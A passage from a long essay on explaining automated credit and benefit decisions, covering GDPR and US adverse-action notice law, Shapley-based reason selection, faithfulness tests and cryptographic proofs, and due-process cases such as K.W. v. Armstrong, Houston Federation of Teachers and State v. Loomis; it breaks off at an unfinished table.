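Neither law obliges the bank to offer such evidence to the applicant. However, the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they process data transparently. If a data protection authority asks the bank to show that its letter describes the rule it applied, the bank could produce the proof. Such a proof would have helped Dun & Bradstreet, if its account was true.

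The bank must also ensure that the letter matches what it has proved. The proof covers a formal statement, such as "H = 1 and U = 1 force a refusal under the committed rule". If an employee turns this into "we refused you because you manage money badly", the proof remains valid but does not support the letter. It would be safer to have the checking program generate the sentence from the proved statement, using wording approved by a regulator and tested with ordinary readers.

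Some explanations that are proved true will still be unclear, such as a sufficient reason with fifteen features. The bank might do better to send a few contrastive reasons, which are often shorter, and keep the full reason for a reviewer. Under the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, complexity does not relieve the bank of its duty to explain, so if no short and true explanation exists for the model's decisions, the bank would have good reason to choose a simpler model.

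Applicants may also overestimate what a proof shows. Someone who reads "verified explanation" above a list of LIME coefficients will probably assume that a program has verified the bank's reasons for refusing her, when it has verified only the arithmetic. The letter should therefore state the exact claim that the program checks in the same plain language as the explanation, for example that the bank refuses everyone with these two entries.

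## United States credit law: adverse-action notices

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants the reasons in a short notice, whereas European law leaves the form of an explanation largely to the lender. The notice supports the Act's ban on discrimination in lending, because a lender that has to explain its refusals is less likely to refuse people for their race or sex. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) cites a Senate report for two further purposes. Applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit standing, and can have a mistake corrected if the lender relied on wrong information.

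### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. The lender must state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to reach the passing score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough.

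The CFPB's official commentary sets further conditions for lenders that use a scoring system:

- The reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

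If the bank in the loan example were American, a notice listing "length of credit history" and "share of card limit used" would be adequate for the first applicant, since a lender need not explain how a factor counted against her. A notice that also listed "late payment" would be harder to judge. It would still name only factors that the rule scores, but the late payment had no effect on her refusal, which makes it an odd choice of principal reason. The commentary does not define "principal", and that word causes most of the difficulty in fitting formal guarantees to these notices.

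Many lenders combine a model with human judgment. Under the commentary, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she failed on her score, they must be factors in the score. If she passed that stage but an employee refused her, they must be factors the employee reviewed. If her score was neither a pass nor a fail and an employee refused her after further review, the reasons must come from both stages. A proof about the model can therefore support the whole notice only when the lender refused her on the score alone.

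The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties for lenders that rely on a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve, the lender must name the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report. She can check the copy for mistakes that an explanation might not reveal.

If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit. The statute, as quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), requires the lender to list these factors in order of their effect on the score. Similar duties apply to employers, landlords and insurers that use such reports.

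A lender cannot substitute the key factors behind a credit score for the ECOA reasons for refusing an application, or the reverse. A late payment may be a key factor because it lowered the score, but not a reason for the refusal if the lender refused the application because of other entries. Someone who receives both lists in one letter may easily dispute the wrong entry.

### Selecting the principal reasons

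The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons, both suited to a scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up. In both, the lender compares her points for each factor with an average and names the factors where she falls furthest short. The average can come from applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or from all applicants.

An invented scorecard shows that the choice matters.

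| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 18 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
| Card use | 5 | 17 | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Late payments | 12 | 15 | 3 | 22 | 10 |

Card use ranks first among the reasons if the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, and credit history ranks first if it compares her with all applicants. Both answers comply. The commentary does not require any single method, and it also accepts any method with results "substantially similar" to those of either one.

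This tolerance is reasonable for a scorecard, where the model sets the points for each factor and the lender chooses only the comparison. The loan rule has no separate points for card use, because heavy card use counts only together with a short history. Machine-learned models contain many interactions of this kind. A lender using such a model must first decide how to divide a joint effect between the factors, and the commentary contains no guidance on that.

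### The regulator's changing guidance

In 2020 the CFPB encouraged the use of machine learning in lending and pointed to the flexibility of the existing rules. Circular 2022-03, cited above, was stricter in tone. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex model if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons for an adverse action, and not understanding its own model is no defence. An endnote describes explanations computed after the decision as approximations and requires lenders to be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

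In September 2023, the CFPB issued Circular 2023-03, which dealt with vague reasons. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders just ticked the closest one. The CFPB said that if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Likewise, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would need to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

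Neither circular approved or rejected SHAP, LIME or any other method by name. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both, along with 65 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Circulars are statements of policy that impose no legal requirements of their own, and lenders must still give accurate reasons under the statute, Regulation B and the commentary. But the withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit statement that lenders must validate an approximation before they rely on it.

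The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The amendment removed liability for neutral-looking lending rules that fall more heavily on a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, written for consumer lawyers who oppose the change, lists adverse-action notices among the parts left untouched. A suit in the federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the amendment. If it survives, accurate notices may become more important, because an applicant who sues under Regulation B will have to show that the lender intended to discriminate, and a false reason in a notice could be evidence of that.

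*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article from July, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May. No such circular appears in *Recent updates*, the bureau's list of its publications. The article's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, which has been withdrawn, so the article probably has the number and date wrong. Lenders should not rely on the article, although its practical advice is sound. It recommends that they document how they turn a model's output into the reasons on a notice, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning independently.

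Federal oversight has become harder to follow from outside. The compliance company Ncontracts reports that from May 2026 the CFPB took down from its website all 35 issues of *Supervisory Highlights*, its reports on what examiners had found at lenders. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records a change that month that ended a requirement for lenders to report why they refused credit to small businesses. Examiners still review lenders for violations of ECOA. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that the bureau revised its procedures for these reviews on 23 July but largely kept their structure.

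Other bodies can enforce consumer finance law if the CFPB does not. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* lists state attorneys general, state regulators and the federal agencies that supervise banks among them, and some of the statutes also let individuals sue. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over practices that included its use of AI models in lending.

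### The Wells Fargo method

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo propose a way to select reasons when factors interact. Their method compares the refused applicant with one reference applicant whom the model would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors.

With two factors, let d₁ and d₂ be the declined applicant's values, a₁ and a₂ the approved applicant's values, and f the model's score, where a higher score means a higher risk of default. The contribution of the first factor is

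E₁ = ½ · [f(d₁, d₂) − f(a₁, d₂)] + ½ · [f(d₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂)]

The first bracket measures the effect of that factor when the other factor has the declined applicant's value, and the second measures it when the other factor has the approved applicant's value. With more factors, this method, called Baseline Shapley, averages over every order of the factors, as SHAP does, but takes the missing values from the one reference record instead of a whole population.

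Nair and colleagues discuss several possible reference applicants. Lenders commonly choose one with the best or nearly the best value for every factor. They could instead use a percentile of each factor, such as the median, or the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant. With the closest point, an applicant can see the smallest change that would have led to approval, but the point differs between applicants, which could be hard to explain to customers. The method works with any of these options, and Nair and colleagues do not choose between them.

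The choice determines what the first loan applicant's notice would contain. In the table, refusal is a score of 1 and acceptance is 0.

| Approved reference applicant | H (short history) | U (heavy card use) | D (late payment) | L (large loan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, light card use, no late payment, small loan | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but with a large loan | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | −1/4 |
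| Identical to her except for light card use | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical to her except for a long history | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row gives exactly the two features that forced the refusal, which improves on SHAP, where the late payment got a positive score. But if the reference applicant asked for a large loan, the late payment ranks equally with the two real reasons. That score comes from imaginary records that combine the refused applicant's late payment with the reference applicant's loan. With either of the closest reference applicants, one of the two real reasons is missing.

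A lender can reduce this problem by averaging over several references. Averaging the bottom two rows gives 1/2 each for history and card use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026), Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov compare each declined applicant in a simulation with 50 applicants who narrowly passed. The result then depends less on any one reference applicant, but the lender still has to choose the 50.

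They also explain why a lender may have to compute contributions for groups of related features. Card use is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing one of these three figures without the others would create a record that no applicant could have. But the lender cannot tell from a large group contribution whether to write "high card use", "high balance" or "low limit". An applicant whose limit is wrong in the bank's records needs to know which reason applied.

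### What it means for a notice to be accurate

A lender that follows the withdrawn circular's advice to validate its explanations must choose how to test their faithfulness, because researchers have proposed many tests and the tests disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse eight of them in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. All eight compare the applicant's record with altered versions of it, but they differ in how they alter the record, which change in the score they count as support for the explanation, and how they combine the results.

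Two of the tests are easy to apply to the loan example. The sufficiency test keeps only the features that the explanation names, and the explanation does well if the model still supports the refusal. The comprehensiveness test removes only those features, and the explanation does well if support for the refusal falls. For the second loan applicant, who fails both parts of the rule, we can treat "removing" a feature as giving it the favourable value.

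| Features named | Sufficiency: keep only these | Comprehensiveness: remove these |
|---|---|---|
| {H, U} | Refused, so it passes | Refused because of D and L, so it fails |
| {H, D} | Accepted, so it fails | Accepted, so it passes |

The two tests rank these explanations in opposite orders because each test checks for a different kind of reason. Both explanations are true, since {H, U} is a sufficient reason for her refusal and {H, D} is a contrastive reason.

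Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if what it states about the model is true, but an adverse-action notice is a bare list of features, which does not state a claim. "Credit history, late payment" could mean that these entries were enough for refusal, that removing them would have prevented it, or that they contributed most to the score. The meaning of the list therefore has to be determined from the purpose of the notice. They test how far the rules and history of ECOA can determine that meaning for the Wells Fargo method, on which the bank has filed a patent application.

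There are good reasons to choose a reference applicant close to the border of approval. The notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, one of the commentary's examples uses people who just passed, and an applicant who wants to improve needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. In the loan example, however, two references are equally close to the first applicant, and a lender that used only one would leave out a real reason. This suggests that the lender should use a group of references.

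Interactions are harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, four factors raise an applicant's log-odds of default, which is the scale on which the model adds up risk:

- A short credit history and high card use together add 4, but neither adds anything alone.
- Late payments add 3.
- Recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally, so history and card use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card-use entry alone would lower the total by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that entry were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

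Suppose her score was 3.5 over the limit for approval. Correcting either her card use or her credit history would get her the loan, but correcting her late payments and inquiries would do so only if both were wrong. The notice would have harmed her by listing late payments and inquiries and omitting the two factors that could each reverse the decision on their own.

This objection to short notices is serious, but it depends on limiting the notice to two reasons. The commentary accepts up to four, and a notice with four would have named every factor. For a real model with twenty factors, a list of four could still omit an interacting pair.

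Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when a model applies one penalty if either of two entries is bad, and both are bad. Correcting one entry leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets credit, even though the pair accounts for the whole penalty. They leave the choice of ranking open and ask lenders to justify the one they use. The research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested explanation tools for lenders in 2023 using different criteria. A lender that advertises a tool as "tested for accuracy" should therefore say which test the tool passed.

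### Sample notices with a guarantee

An explanation with a formal guarantee avoids part of this problem because its claim has to be explicit. The table shows what a bank might send the first loan applicant.

| Guarantee | Sample notice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | "Principal reasons: length of credit history; share of card limit used. We refuse every applicant with a history under two years and card use above 80%." |
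| Certified recourse | "We would have approved this application if you had used 80% or less of your card limit and everything else had stayed the same." |
| Cryptographic proof | "Principal reasons: length of credit history; share of card limit used. You can run a program to confirm that these two entries forced a refusal under our registered lending model, version 7." |

The notice with a sufficient reason tells her more than the law requires, since the bank could have stopped after the first sentence.

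### Whether a sufficient reason is a principal reason

The commentary already requires something very similar when a lender automatically refuses anyone with a particular negative entry, such as a bankruptcy. The lender must disclose that specific factor, which is a sufficient reason with one feature. The loan rule works the same way except that it needs two entries, so {H, U} would be a natural notice for the first applicant.

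The bank should give the second applicant both sufficient reasons, as under European law, because it may not leave out a principal reason. The notice would then name all four features, which is within the recommended number.

This approach becomes less helpful as models grow. A single sufficient reason might contain seven features, and the full set of reasons might include nearly every feature in the model. If the bank listed only four of the seven, those four would no longer be guaranteed to force the refusal. The bank would also need a rule for choosing them, because a sufficient reason does not rank its features. The lack of a ranking also rules out using sufficient reasons for the FCRA's key factors, which the lender must list in order of their effect on the score. An attribution does rank features, although the ranking depends on the comparison.

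Numerical features raise another problem. Suppose a model refuses a woman earning $200,000 because of her heavy debts, but would accept someone with the same debts who earned $2 million. The sufficient reason must then include her income, because the refusal does not hold for every income. Listing "income" on her notice would be logically true, but most people would find it absurd.

The bank could avoid this by letting the other features vary only within the range of ordinary approved applicants. It would then have to choose that range, much as the Wells Fargo method requires it to choose a reference applicant. If the range is so narrow that it covers only people who barely passed, almost any shortfall is enough by itself for refusal, and the bank could pick whichever one it liked as the reason.

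A lender could defend its use of sufficient reasons under the existing commentary, since various methods are acceptable and the model scored every feature in the list. The defence would be strongest for a model that has few features or is written as rules. When there are several sufficient reasons, the lender should report them all. The defence would be weaker for a large model where the lender had to shorten the list, because the proof shows that the longer list was enough for refusal, but the legal question is about the shorter one.

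### Why recourse is a different question

A notice has to give the reasons for a refusal, which can differ from the changes that would lead to approval. The only useful change the first loan applicant can make this month is to pay down her card. But a notice that mentioned only her card debt would leave out her short credit history, which was just as necessary for the refusal, and would probably break the rule against omitting a principal reason.

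The omission could also hide a mistake. She cannot lengthen her credit history, so a program that searches for recourse leaves it out. But the bank's record of that history might be wrong, for example because the credit agency failed to link an old account to her name. Correcting the record would reverse the refusal without any change in her behaviour. She would have no reason to check it if the notice told her only to pay down her card.

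In the experiment described earlier, notices built from SHAP and LIME scores often listed no feature that would reverse the decision if the applicant changed it alone. This is strong evidence that such notices are poor advice, but it does not show that they break the law. A lender need not tell applicants how to qualify, and a factor that nobody can change may still be a principal reason for the decision.

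Recourse does serve one of the purposes in the Senate report, since people cannot improve their credit standing without knowing what to improve. A lender could add it as a separate statement below the reasons. The sample notice in the table would then begin with the same two reasons as the others and end with the offer of approval at 80% card use. The offer would need the conditions and time limit described earlier.

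### What a cryptographic proof would add for an examiner

An examiner with access to the lender's model can run it herself, so she does not need a proof that keeps it hidden. With six groups of features and one reference applicant, Baseline Shapley takes 64 runs, which finish almost immediately for a typical credit model. Checking a sample of notices this way would take far less computation than having the lender produce a zero-knowledge proof for each one.

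Her difficulty is knowing whether the bank has given her what it actually used. The table of reference applicants shows how much room there is: by switching references, the bank could send the first loan applicant four different sets of contributions without altering its model. It could also choose the most convenient reference after a complaint arrives. A dated commitment would prevent this. It should cover everything that affects the list of reasons:

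- the model and its cutoff
- the reference applicants, or the rule for choosing them
- the grouping of features into factors
- the number of reasons and the wording for each factor.

The bank would open the commitment for the examiner, who could confirm that the files matched it and then recompute the notices. She would still need evidence that the bank had used the committed model for its decisions, so she could compare the recorded decisions with the model's output. A single unexplained mismatch would reveal a different model or an employee's intervention. If every record matched, that would be good evidence that the bank had used the committed model, though it could in principle have altered the records too. Altering them would be much harder if the bank had attached a proof to each notice when sending it.

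A zero-knowledge proof is more useful to people the lender won't allow to see the model. An applicant could use one to check her own notice, and a lawyer could compare several clients' notices to confirm that the same model produced them all. A state attorney general could do the same before deciding whether to demand the model. These uses may become more valuable if federal examiners publish less of what they find.

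As with LIME, a valid proof does not guarantee that the reasons are the right ones. If the bank committed to a reference applicant with a large loan, it could prove that the late payment contributed 5/12, so an examiner should also review the choice of reference applicant.

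## Due process: what courts have required and accepted

Due process binds public bodies in the United States but not private lenders. The "property" it protects includes benefits someone already receives and jobs an employer can end only for good cause.

### Notice, a hearing and the three factors

In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a welfare agency must hold a hearing before it stops someone's payments. The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) lists what that hearing must include:

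- timely notice that details the reasons
- a chance to confront hostile witnesses and to present arguments and evidence orally
- a lawyer, if the person hires one
- an impartial decision-maker
- a decision that rests only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of the reasons and evidence behind it.

Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency wrote to tell him that his disability seemed to have ended, and gave its reasons. He disputed one of them by letter, but the agency stopped the benefits. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, and at the time people waited more than a year for the result. He argued that he should have had the hearing before the benefits stopped.

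The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Roughly, due process requires another safeguard if the harm from the mistakes it would prevent outweighs its cost. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court thought that disabled workers were generally less desperate than people on welfare, that an oral hearing adds little when a decision turns on doctors' reports, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. It also relied on the agency giving its reasons in advance and letting the person's representative see all the evidence. People assessed by a secret model often receive less of this information than Eldridge did.

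### What a notice must explain

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor records each person's needs on a form, and software converts the form into an annual budget. The software starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each entry. For one woman in 2011, the fixed sum was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the total for the remaining entries in the same way.

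The state attached this calculation and the assessor's form to the notice of each new budget. The tool is a sum, so each line shows exactly what that entry contributed, without the choices that affect a SHAP value. The federal courts still found the notice inadequate. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho quoted the appeals court's reason, that the notice "did not specify why participants' budgets had decreased". The calculation showed how the tool reached the new total but not what had changed since the previous year, which participants needed to know.

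For a tool of this kind, the missing explanation is easy to compute. If entry i was worth aᵢ last year and bᵢ this year, and the fixed sum fell from A to B, then

cut = (A − B) + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose last year's assessor recorded that a man needed "total support" with using the toilet, worth $6,000, and this year's recorded "assistance", worth $4,000. If nothing else changed, that entry explains the whole $2,000 cut, and he knows what to dispute. If his entries are the same in both years but his budget still fell, the state must have changed the tool. In credit law, the lender chooses which applicant to compare someone with, but here the courts in effect required a comparison with the same person a year earlier.

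Naming the changed entry was still not enough. In the state's third draft of the notice, the assessor would list the changes and tick a box to confirm that she had "observed or verified" them. Judge Lynn Winmill rejected the draft because an assessor who had relied on someone else's comments could tick the box and explain nothing further, so the participant would not know what evidence to answer. A proof about the budget software could not have supplied this information, because the proof would not show how the assessor arrived at an entry.

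Many participants would also have needed help to use a better notice. About 39% had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Winmill ruled that the state must get a competent person to commit to helping with the appeal before confirming a cut.

Arkansas also lost a case over its written explanations. Counsel Stack's *Elder v. Putnam* (2021) describes how, in January 2016, the state replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for deciding how much home care disabled people needed. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that the new assessments cut Ethel Jacobs to 35 hours a week and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and whose parents were paid for 56 hours, to 32. Ledgerwood won an administrative appeal. Jacobs went to trial, and the judge found the written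 explanation of her cut inadequate.

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), Jacobs won on notice and obtained a permanent injunction, but she lost on her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards for its decisions. The judge had earlier protected her hours while the case was pending but declined to stop the state from using the algorithm, so her victory did not remove it (docket in Justia, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016).

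Michigan's unemployment agency gave people even less information for contesting its decisions. From 2013 to 2015, its MiDAS system determined, often without staff review, that claimants had committed fraud. When it found a mismatch in someone's records, it sent a questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion, often to an online account the person no longer checked. It treated a failure to respond as evidence of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings and reversed 93% of them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let due process claims against agency officials proceed. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state itself.

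### Checking a secret calculation

Houston's school district used a score called EVAAS to measure how much teachers improved their students' test results. SAS, a private company, calculated the score with software it kept secret even from the district. The score compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average. The district divided the score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and rated a teacher "well below" average if the result was under −2. A teacher at −2.01 was in a lower category than one at −1.99, although the union's expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

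The district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and aimed to retain no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective. Teachers received general descriptions of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them, showing the share of each student's teaching credited to them. They did not receive the software or the statewide data.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because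 it would have to pay to reanalyze the whole district, which could change everyone else's results.

The judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. A description of the laboratory's methods did not satisfy due process, because the controllers could not test the samples themselves. The judge applied the same reasoning to the scores, but he did not order SAS to reveal its software. He wrote that if secret algorithms cannot be reconciled with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

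The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial, but no trial took place. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the parties settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them.

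Winmill's Idaho case involved a narrower secret, a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages that assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. Assessors copied the scores by hand onto three worksheets, and a few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at specific questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would prepare their answers.

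Winmill applied *Mathews* and found that the risk of arithmetical, clerical and substantive mistakes outweighed this harm. Participants needed only the relevant pages of the booklet, and a protective order could limit what people did with them. Idaho later considered another tool, whose publisher barred participants from seeing the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a second judge found that policy unconstitutional too.

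The best-known ruling, in the case of Eric Loomis, went the other way. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the tool behind the Florida data used in the experiments on attributions. COMPAS rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 on three scales, and Loomis scored high on all of them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

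In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, although the judge had considered his COMPAS scores. Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting as a trade secret. The court reasoned that he could check the answers, that the judge had seen nothing he had not, and that the score was only one factor among several.

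The court restricted later use of the tool. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not determine whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Any report containing them must warn the judge about the secret weights, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, and research suggesting that COMPAS may classify too many minority offenders as high-risk. It must also state that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that the developer intended the tool for corrections staff.

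The outcomes in Houston and Wisconsin differ for two main reasons. First, Loomis could inspect his own inputs, while a teacher's score also depended on other students' results that she could not see. Second, the Houston score was close to decisive, while Loomis's judge later stated that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge's statement deserves some scepticism, because he had named the risk tools among his reasons at sentencing and nobody can test his claim by repeating the decision without them.

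### Challenging the tool itself

Due process has been less useful to people who argue that a model works badly. The Houston teachers claimed that EVAAS was biased against large groups of teachers, volatile from year to year and inconsistent with other measures of their work. To win, they had to show that no rational official could think it served the district's goal. Their own expert accepted that the score was correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the judge rejected the claim, holding that governments may use "blunt tools" with marginal results. He also rejected claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and violated equal protection.

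The US District Court for the District of Idaho went further because of how the state had built its budget tool. Staff began with 3,512 participants' records, but the software could use only 733 of them. Many of the others were plainly wrong or incomplete, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10% to 15% of participants. People had once reviewed the software's figures, and 62% of budgets went up on review, but the state abolished that process. The state also knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so.

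Winmill held that this unreliability itself violated due process. Together, the two rulings suggest that an agency may use a crude measure but takes a serious legal risk if it knows the measure fails hundreds of people and does not test it. The judge ordered four plans within 90 days: to open the booklet for appeals, provide helpers, define the "health and safety" standard that decided many appeals, and repair and regularly test the tool. The parties also agreed that participants and the public could inspect the state's budget methods. Repairing the tool has taken much longer. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

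In Arkansas, the most effective challenge to the algorithm was about public notice and had little to do with explanations. Disabled residents sued in state court, alleging that the new system had cut their care hours by 43% on average. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the state responded with an emergency rule, and that the judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The ban stopped the algorithm for everyone, but it ended when the state adopted a new rule properly, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) recounts.

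### European rulings on public bodies

European courts have addressed similar problems under privacy, administrative and freedom of information law. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check its account of how SyRI worked. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. It declared the law without binding effect, which ended the programme.

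In April 2019, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on an algorithm that had assigned teachers to posts, in some cases far from home and against their stated preferences. The court held that the people affected must be able to know the rule inside such an algorithm, and that a judge must be able to review it fully. It was impossible to understand how the system had assigned the posts, and that was enough to invalidate the procedure. In a second judgment that December, the court added that a company supplying software to a public authority cannot rely on secrecy to prevent such disclosure or review.

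Spain's Supreme Court went furthest on disclosure. The program BOSCO determines whether households qualify for an electricity discount. The transparency group Civio believed BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The lower courts refused, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio should have access. With the code, outsiders can compare the program with the legal rules it is meant to apply. Access to the code goes beyond what *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires, which is to give an applicant an intelligible explanation rather than a formula.

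A zero-knowledge proof is less likely to satisfy these rulings than the American ones. The Italian and Spanish courts wanted people to know the rule, which such a proof is designed to hide. The proof would fit the SyRI judgment better, since that court objected partly because nobody could verify the system. But it would not by itself justify combining so much personal data.

### Explanations as evidence

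No party in these cases relied on a SHAP or LIME attribution, a logical proof or a cryptographic proof. Idaho's itemised budgets are the closest example. We therefore have to infer how a judge would treat an explanation with formal guarantees from the general rules on technical evidence.

Those rules would not have affected Loomis's sentencing, and they mostly do not bind benefit hearings. They matter in an ordinary federal trial, such as a discrimination suit against a lender. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) suggests several factors for judging reliability:

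- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
- standards that control how people use the method
- general acceptance among the relevant experts.

A proved sufficient reason does well on testing and error rate. The claim that a short history and heavy card use always lead to refusal is either true or false of the model, and the opposing expert can test it by looking for a counterexample. SHAP has no comparable error rate because experts have no agreed correct attribution to measure it against. General acceptance may favour SHAP because many practitioners use it, although the other side could cross-examine effectively using the evidence that explanation methods contradict each other.

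Courts already accept a technique related to cryptographic commitments for showing that a file has not changed. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that an electronic copy matches the original, usually by comparing hash values. Zero-knowledge proofs are less familiar, and a judge would probably want an expert to explain both the mathematics and the exact statement proved.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for public comment a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Under the draft, a party offering such evidence would have to meet the reliability standards of Rule 702, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. The comment period closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. As drafted, it would probably cover a program that reports "proof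 valid", so a party could not avoid questions about the program's reliability by offering its output without an expert.

A guaranteed explanation should be easier to admit than an attribution, but only for the claim it proves. Evidence must also help to decide the issue in dispute, so a judge might exclude a proof that a lender ran LIME correctly if the dispute is about why the lender refused the applicant. Jurors may also hear "mathematically proved" and conclude that the decision was right. A judge can exclude the proof if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence, or can tell the jury exactly what the proof covers.

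### Weighing the guarantees under *Mathews*

The second *Mathews* factor concerns how many mistakes a safeguard would prevent, and the third concerns the burden of providing it. Both differ from one guarantee to another.

| Guarantee | Errors it could help reveal | Errors it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
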